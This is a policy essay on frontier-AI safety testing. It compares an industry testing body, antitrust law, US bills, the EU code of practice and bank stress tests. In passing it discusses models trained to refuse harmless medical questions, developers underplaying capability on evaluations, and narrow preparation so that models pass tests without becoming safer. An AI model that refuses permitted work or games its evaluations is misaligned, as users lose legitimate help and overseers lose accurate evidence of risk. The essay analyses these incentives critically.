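| INPO | How utilities run their nuclear plants | A bad grade in front of other executives, and higher premiums | A regulator can shut the plant |
| Responsible Care, first decade | Whether members follow its codes, by their own account | Very little | None to enforce the codes |
| AMTSO | How laboratories test security products | The laboratory cannot claim that its test met the standard | None |
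| SAFA, as reported | Developers' practices and auditors' qualifications; perhaps models | Not announced | None planned |

INPO differs from the other two because outsiders can act on what it finds. The insurer can charge a bad plant more and the government can close it, so a utility that ignores its peers takes a large financial risk. INPO's inspectors also visit the plants in person, which Responsible Care did not require in its early years.

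AI developers could copy the inspections and the private grades, but competition makes this harder for them than it was for the utilities, most of which sold electricity in separate territories and lost little by teaching one another. If engineers from OpenAI inspected Anthropic, they could bring back ideas worth billions of dollars. SAFA would probably need inspectors from outside the industry for its most sensitive work, and they would know less about running a frontier developer than a utility's engineers know about running a reactor.

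### What competition law allows

US and EU competition law both restrict what SAFA's members may agree among themselves. Section 1 of the US Sherman Act prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts condemn some agreements, such as price-fixing, almost automatically, but judge most others by the "rule of reason", which weighs the harm to competition against the benefits. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union contains a similar prohibition, but exempts agreements that benefit consumers and restrict competition no more than necessary.

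Agreeing on a common test is usually legal if the process is fair, but American courts have punished companies for abusing the process. In the 1980s, makers of steel pipe for electrical wiring recruited people to vote at a meeting of a fire-safety association to keep plastic pipe out of its standard. The Supreme Court ruled in *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988) that they could be liable even though they had followed the association's voting rules. A frontier developer that packed a SAFA committee to keep out open-weight models would run the same risk.

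European guidelines from 2023 normally treat a standard as harmless if anyone affected can take part, the procedure is open, companies can use the standard on fair terms, and nobody has to comply with it. If SAFA required its members to pass a safety test before releasing a model, the rule would not meet the last condition, and SAFA would have to justify it on its merits.

Sharing results is riskier when they reveal a company's plans. A rival that sees a report on an unreleased model may learn what the model can do and when it is likely to be released. Competitors that exchange such information privately can break European law even if they make no further agreement. A shared tester can reduce this risk by giving each company only its own results and publishing comparisons after the models are on sale.

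An agreement to delay releases is the most vulnerable to an antitrust challenge, because it keeps a better product from customers, and good intentions may not be a sufficient defense. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that bidding would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court refused to accept that competition itself was too dangerous to allow. A temporary pause to fix a specific flaw is easier to defend than a general ban on bidding, but no American court has ruled on such a pause among AI developers.

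Regulators have good reason to be suspicious of rivals who cooperate on safety. In 1969 the US Justice Department accused American carmakers of using a joint research programme to hold back pollution controls, and the companies settled. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust more thoroughly than the law required. Daimler escaped a fine by reporting the others. Both cases involved something close to a weak common standard, so competition law can protect the public from one of SAFA's main dangers. But it may also discourage developers from agreeing to do more on safety than they would alone.

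The US National Cooperative Research and Production Act already gives joint research ventures some protection. Courts must judge them under the rule of reason, and companies that notify the government of a venture before they are sued can limit any damages to the actual loss, instead of three times that amount. Congress extended similar protection to standards bodies in 2004, but not to the companies that take part in them, so SAFA might be better protected than Google, OpenAI or Anthropic. The companies can also ask the Justice Department whether it would challenge a particular plan, although a favourable answer does not stop private lawsuits. American law also generally lets competitors lobby together for a compulsory delay that they could not legally arrange among themselves.

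A writer in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, argues that uncertainty about these rules discourages developers from cooperating on safety and that policymakers should give them clearer protection. The writer notes that Anthropic has said it expects it would slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. A company may announce such a policy by itself, but negotiating the dates and terms with its rivals could turn the announcement into the kind of agreement that the Sherman Act covers.

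Government oversight would make such cooperation legally safer. In *Gordon v. New York Stock Exchange* (1975), the Supreme Court protected stockbrokers from an antitrust claim over commission rates they had fixed together, because Congress had given the SEC authority over those rates. If Congress gave an agency similar authority over a testing body, that body would have a much stronger defence when it asked developers to wait. SAFA's founders would not have that defence, so the coordinated slowdown Hassabis proposed would be legally riskiest in the version the companies are now building.

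## What changes when common testing becomes compulsory

When a government makes a test compulsory, a developer can no longer stay out for fear of a bad result or, as many health plans did, withdraw after getting one. A company that spends a month on a voluntary test may fall behind its rivals, but a compulsory test delays them all equally. Foreign developers outside the law's reach could still gain ground.

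### How developers can avoid or prepare for a required test

Most proposed laws apply only above a threshold, often 10²⁶ computing operations in training. Suppose a training run just above the threshold would earn a developer $40 million more than one just below it, but the required tests and audits would cost $60 million. The developer would stay just below the threshold. A company planning a run ten times larger would not shrink it that far to avoid the tests, so a threshold mostly changes the behaviour of developers near it.

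A developer can also use a model internally without releasing it. If the law applies only to release, the company can have the model write code and do research while it waits for permission to sell it. Such a law would not address the internal risks that worry Apollo Research, and the wait would hurt the developer less than it appears to.

A company that dislikes a compulsory safety test could also launch its model elsewhere first. In 2024 Meta withheld from the European Union a version of its Llama model that could interpret images, blaming an unpredictable regulatory environment, though that dispute was mainly about data protection.

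Compulsory testing gives developers that take the test a stronger reason to prepare narrowly for it. If failing would cost a company $500 million in delayed sales, and $20 million of practice would make failure five percentage points less likely, the practice would save $25 million on average, more than it costs. This is true whether or not the practice makes the model safer. If the company moves staff to this practice from work on dangers the test does not cover, the model could pass more easily and be more dangerous overall.

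### The White House commitment and its deadlines

The White House accord of 29 September 2026 is formally called the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. Its six signatories promised to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment, give staff enough authority to stop models from hacking, bring in outside assessors and have an independent board committee review progress. Some later reports list SpaceX, which owns xAI, as a signatory in xAI's place.

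President Trump called the agreement "morally binding", as Duball reports, but it creates no legal duty. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) welcomes the agreement as a step towards self-regulation but notes that other questions about governing frontier AI remain unanswered.

On 3 December the White House's AI task force, also called the SI Force, agreed dates with the companies for four goals in their accord. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), quoting Semafor, calls the accord "nonbinding". Each company is to hire an external auditor and set up an internal team to monitor its models' safety by 31 December. Companies face no penalty for being late, according to *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026). Stan reports that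 the dates for control standards and board reviews fall in January. The companies will therefore choose their auditors before they have to settle the standards those auditors might check.

A company that missed the deadline would still take a risk. The federal government buys AI, and the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic showed that the government can punish a developer without a new law. A broken public promise can also count as deception under consumer-protection law. The Federal Trade Commission enforces that law, but Trump left the commission out when he listed the agencies that would deal with misuse of AI.

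### Whether release already depends on government approval

American developers do not legally need permission to release a model. The relevant section of Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 expressly does not authorise "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". The White House finalised a voluntary testing framework in August but had not made it public a month later, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Tucker (2026) reported in *The government's AI guardrails are taking shape behind closed doors* that the new process could influence how companies develop advanced AI, even though many of its details were confidential.

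The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that the administration's actions since April amount to "a de facto licensing regime", and says experts across the political spectrum agree. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), published in the AI policy newsletter Transformer, similarly says that a bill requiring approval before release would in effect formalise what the administration already does.

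These are outsiders' judgements, and the Center for American Progress is a frequent critic of the administration. But the judgements fit Marcus's account of a confidential framework for deciding which models companies may release. Developers of the most capable American models most likely treat government approval as a condition of release, although no statute requires it.

When a standard is unpublished, developers don't know exactly what officials will look for, so it is harder to prepare narrowly for the test. But good relations with those officials also become valuable, and a developer can build them without improving its model. A developer whose model is rejected has no published rule to cite in an appeal. Customers cannot tell whether officials approved a model because it was safe, because its developer had friends in government, or because the officials had no time to look closely.

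### The three bills in Congress

All three main bills would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department and give the government power to block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

| Bill | Who tests | Main condition for release | Who can stop a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER | Independent verification organisations | No binding federal safety standard | The commerce secretary, by emergency order |
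| SAFE AI | Government evaluators inside the companies | The model meets government safety standards | The commerce secretary |
| MONITOR | Independent verification organisations | Government approval | The government, by refusing approval |

The FRONTIER Act is the oldest of these bills. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, worked on the original with Jay Obernolte, a Republican, who has not formally joined her revised version. The July version sorted developers into tiers, according to Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026).

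| Tier in the July bill | Whom it covered | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone training a model with more than 10²⁶ operations | Publish a report on each new model's capabilities and risks |
| Large | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development | Also publish a safety framework and a redacted annual audit |
| Very large | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI development | Also hire a verification organisation for continuous assessment |

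Tiers based on spending are harder to avoid than a threshold for a single training run, because a company would have to cut its total AI spending, and the bill also counted its affiliates' spending. But the bill would have required continuous assessment only for the largest developers, so a smaller company with an equally dangerous model would have escaped it.

The July bill also let each very large developer choose its own licensed verification organisation, as polluting plants in Gujarat chose their own certified auditors. But it required the Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, to report every year on how independent these organisations were from the industry.

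The bill would have let the commerce secretary restrict a model's development, release or internal use only after finding an imminent catastrophic risk. It defined a catastrophe as at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, from one of several listed causes. A provisional order would have expired after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the secretary made a fresh finding. The secretary would have had to justify the order at a hearing.

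The burden of proof affects how a developer treats its testers. MONITOR keeps a model off the market until the government approves it, so a developer that wants to sell soon has an incentive to hand over evidence quickly. FRONTIER lets a model go on sale unless the secretary proves that it is dangerous, so a developer gains from being slow and saying little.

The July bill countered this by giving verification organisations access to unredacted records at any time and setting fines of up to $1 million a day for each violation. A company with $10 billion in annual revenue takes in about $27 million a day, so it could afford one such fine for a long time. Ignoring an emergency order would have cost up to $10 million a day for each violation, and doing so wilfully would have been a crime.

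Another clause would have made these orders the only way for any federal official to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. If release now depends on informal approval, that clause could have reduced the government's practical power while making its legal power clearer. Developers would have gained a right to a hearing, which they apparently don't have today.

The SAFE AI Act would be harder to avoid. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published its outline on 19 November and a discussion draft on 2 December. It is the only one of the three with formal support from both parties. Government evaluators would work inside the companies and test models before internal use as well as release, so companies could no longer avoid the test by keeping a model in-house. Developers would also be liable for unintended actions their models take against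 outsiders, so a company that passed every required test could still have a financial reason to look for dangers the tests missed.

The draft would also let CAISI limit how fast companies increase their models' capabilities and require a set level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues say this could amount to a ban on fully automated AI research. Like the slowdown Hassabis proposed, such a limit would spare developers from having to hold back alone, but it would bind only those rivals that the American government can reach.

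According to Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), the bill would also require safety frameworks, incident reports and greater transparency. Most measures would take effect after 18 months, but the commerce secretary would get emergency powers almost immediately. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and its successor in November. At that pace, developers could release many more models before the testing rules applied, and they would have time to release a risky model early.

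Senator Adam Schiff announced the MONITOR Act on 3 December. It would regulate the "most advanced--and most dangerous" AI development, according to his press release, carried by Targeted News Service. A licensing system of this kind depends heavily on how many models the testers can handle. If developers submitted six models a month and testers could examine four, the backlog would reach 12 models after six months, and a newly submitted model would wait three months. Officials would face pressure to approve models after a quick look. SAFE's plan to place government evaluators in every company could also suffer from too little testing capacity, since CAISI is a tiny office and had no permanent leader when ABC News reported on it in November.

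Developers also try to influence what a compulsory test would require. In October, four months after Amodei called for the government to have power to block releases, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, judges the bill much weaker than FRONTIER and says it could arguably make stopping a dangerous model legally harder than it is now. Anthropic may have thought that a modest bill had a better chance of passing. But a company can sincerely support regulation and still prefer a version that rarely delays its own products.

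None of the three bills is close to becoming law. Trump still opposed federal legislation when the companies signed the White House commitment.

### External evaluation in Europe and disclosure in California

The EU's AI Act puts legal duties on developers of general-purpose models that pose a "systemic risk". The law presumes that a model poses one if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the FRONTIER Act's threshold. Developers can show that they comply by following a code of practice that the European Commission published in July 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral signed it. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. Meta is still bound by the law and has to show in some other way that it complies.

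The code asks developers to have qualified, independent outsiders evaluate a model for each systemic risk, with two exemptions. A developer can skip the outside evaluation if the model is similarly safe to, or safer than, one that has already been through a full assessment. The developer is also exempt if it searched early for qualified evaluators, for instance with a public call lasting 20 business days, and found none.

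The exemption for similar models saves developers from paying for a full evaluation of every cheaper version of a model. To qualify, the new model must score at most negligibly higher than the old one on quick benchmarks related to the risk. The developer therefore benefits from low scores, so it may not try very hard to bring out the model's full ability.

The other exemption could reward a half-hearted search, especially while qualified evaluators are scarce. A developer might offer low fees or restrictive terms, receive no acceptable applications and go ahead alone. The code discourages this by having the developer treat the missing evaluation as extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. But the Commission can challenge that decision only after the developer has made it. The Commission gained the power to enforce these duties in August 2026 and can fine a developer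 up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with annual revenue of $20 billion, the maximum would be $600 million, far more than an outside evaluation costs.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect in January 2026, does not require outside testing. A developer that has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and has more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a safety framework and follow it. When it releases a new model, it must also disclose the extent to which it used outside evaluators, even if it used none.

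The state can fine a developer up to $1 million for each violation, including failure to follow its own framework. This makes published promises more credible, but it also gives lawyers a reason to make them vague. A promise to "consider appropriate safeguards" is much harder to break than a promise to delay any model that scores above 20% on a particular test. In July, the Future of Life Institute complained that some frameworks lacked numerical thresholds. That is consistent with this incentive, though the frameworks were also vague before the law.

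New York and Illinois have passed their own frontier laws, which also cover transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). Legislatures can agree on laws like these more easily than on a required test, because they don't have to decide what score is safe enough. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus on publishing safety frameworks.

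### Bank stress tests

Large American banks have faced a compulsory common test since the financial crisis. Each year the Federal Reserve invents a severe recession and estimates how much each bank would lose in it. In the 2025 scenario, unemployment rose to 10% and house prices fell by a third. The Fed publishes the scenario in advance and applies its own models to data from the banks, but for years it kept most details of those models secret.

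The result affects how much capital a bank must hold. Capital is money from shareholders and retained profits, which absorbs losses before depositors and other creditors lose anything. Since 2020 the Fed has set each bank's stress capital buffer roughly as follows:

buffer = starting capital ratio − lowest ratio in the scenario + one year's planned dividends

The Fed sets a bank's buffer by adding the fall in its capital ratio during an imaginary recession to its planned dividends, both measured as a percentage of risk-weighted assets. The buffer cannot be less than 2.5%. Suppose a bank has $500 billion in risk-weighted assets, its capital ratio falls from 12% to 9% in the recession, and it plans dividends worth 0.6%. Its buffer is 3.6%, or $18 billion.

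Now suppose the Fed's model predicts losses of 8% on one kind of loan and 6% on another, although the two are equally risky. A bank that knew this could move $50 billion from the first kind to the second. Its predicted losses would fall by $1 billion, and its required buffer would fall to 3.4%, or $17 billion. The bank would need less capital without being any safer. An AI developer that knew exactly how a required test scored its model's answers could gain in a similar way.

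Banks seem to adjust to the test. Cornett, Minnick, Schorno and Tehranian (2020) found in *An examination of bank behavior around Federal Reserve stress tests* that tested banks raised their capital ratios more than other banks did in the quarter the Fed used as its starting point, then reversed the increase. This resembles a developer submitting an unusually cautious version of a model and relaxing it after approval.

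Keeping the model secret does not stop banks from learning what to expect. Glasserman and Tangirala (2015), in *Are the Federal Reserve's Stress Test Results Predictable?*, found that the losses projected for the same banks in 2013 and 2014 were almost perfectly correlated. Some of this consistency is reasonable, since a bank's loans do not change completely in a year, but a bank that can predict its result this well from the previous year's does not need to see the model. Glasserman and Tangirala recommended more varied scenarios. An AI tester could similarly vary the kinds of danger it looks for, as well as the questions.

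The banks have a good case for disclosure. Their required capital can change noticeably from year to year even when their business has hardly changed, which makes it hard to plan lending and dividends. Banks also cannot correct mistakes in models they have never seen. In 2024 Goldman Sachs challenged its result, and the Fed lowered the bank's capital buffer from 6.4% to 6.2%. That December, banking associations sued the Fed, arguing that the law entitled the public to comment on the models and scenarios before the Fed used them to set capital requirements.

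The Fed moved much closer to the banks' position in 2025. In April it proposed averaging two years of results to make the buffers steadier. In October it proposed publishing its models and inviting comments on them and on each year's scenario. Michael Barr, a Fed governor who opposed the October plan, warned that banks could adjust their balance sheets to suit the models and that the test would be slower to change. In February 2026 the Fed voted to leave existing buffers in place until 2027 while it considered the comments.

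In its October plan, the Fed proposed moving the date on which it measures banks' balance sheets from 31 December back to 30 September, before the draft scenario comes out. Otherwise, banks could see the draft and sell the assets it would hit hardest before they were measured. An AI regulator could take a similar precaution by requiring developers to submit a finished model before it chose the test questions, though it would also need to check that customers received the same model.

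The worst experience with a published test involved Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two large companies that guarantee American mortgages. Their regulator had published its stress test in detail as a rule. Frame, Gerardi and Willen's *The Failure of Supervisory Stress Testing* (2015) found that the regulator never updated the model's estimates as the mortgage market changed, and that its house-price scenario was much milder than the crash that followed. Both companies were still passing the test in the summer of 2008, shortly before the government took them over. Publishing the model was only partly to blame, because a regulator can publish a good model and keep it current. But a regulator that has to go through a formal process for every change will make fewer changes. AI models change much faster than mortgages, so an AI test fixed by regulation could be out of date within months.

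Silicon Valley Bank shows a problem with thresholds. It grew quickly, but the rules phased in the stress test, so it would not have faced one until 2024. It failed in March 2023, largely because rising interest rates had reduced the value of its bonds. Earlier testing might not have helped, because the Fed's main scenarios at the time assumed low or falling rates. An AI developer could also become dangerous before the law required a test, or pass a test that missed its main weakness.

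*Model Secrecy and Stress Tests* (Leitner and Williams, 2023) analyses mathematically whether a regulator should reveal how it tests banks. In the model, banks game a test they understand, but they may avoid useful investments for fear of failing a secret one. The regulator can reduce this caution by making the secret test easier, but in some circumstances it does better to reveal part of the test. Secret tests could make AI developers overcautious too. A company that didn't know which medical answers would fail a required test might train its model to refuse most medical questions, including harmless ones.

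Legal penalties make it harder to keep test questions fully secret. A voluntary tester can keep its questions private because a developer that dislikes the result can ignore it. If the government blocks a model worth billions of dollars, the developer will want to examine the evidence and challenge it in court, as the July version of FRONTIER would have allowed. A regulator could publish its scoring rules and thousands of practice questions while keeping the real ones secret, as MLCommons does. It might still have to show some real questions to a judge and the developer's lawyers, so it would need enough new ones to replace them.
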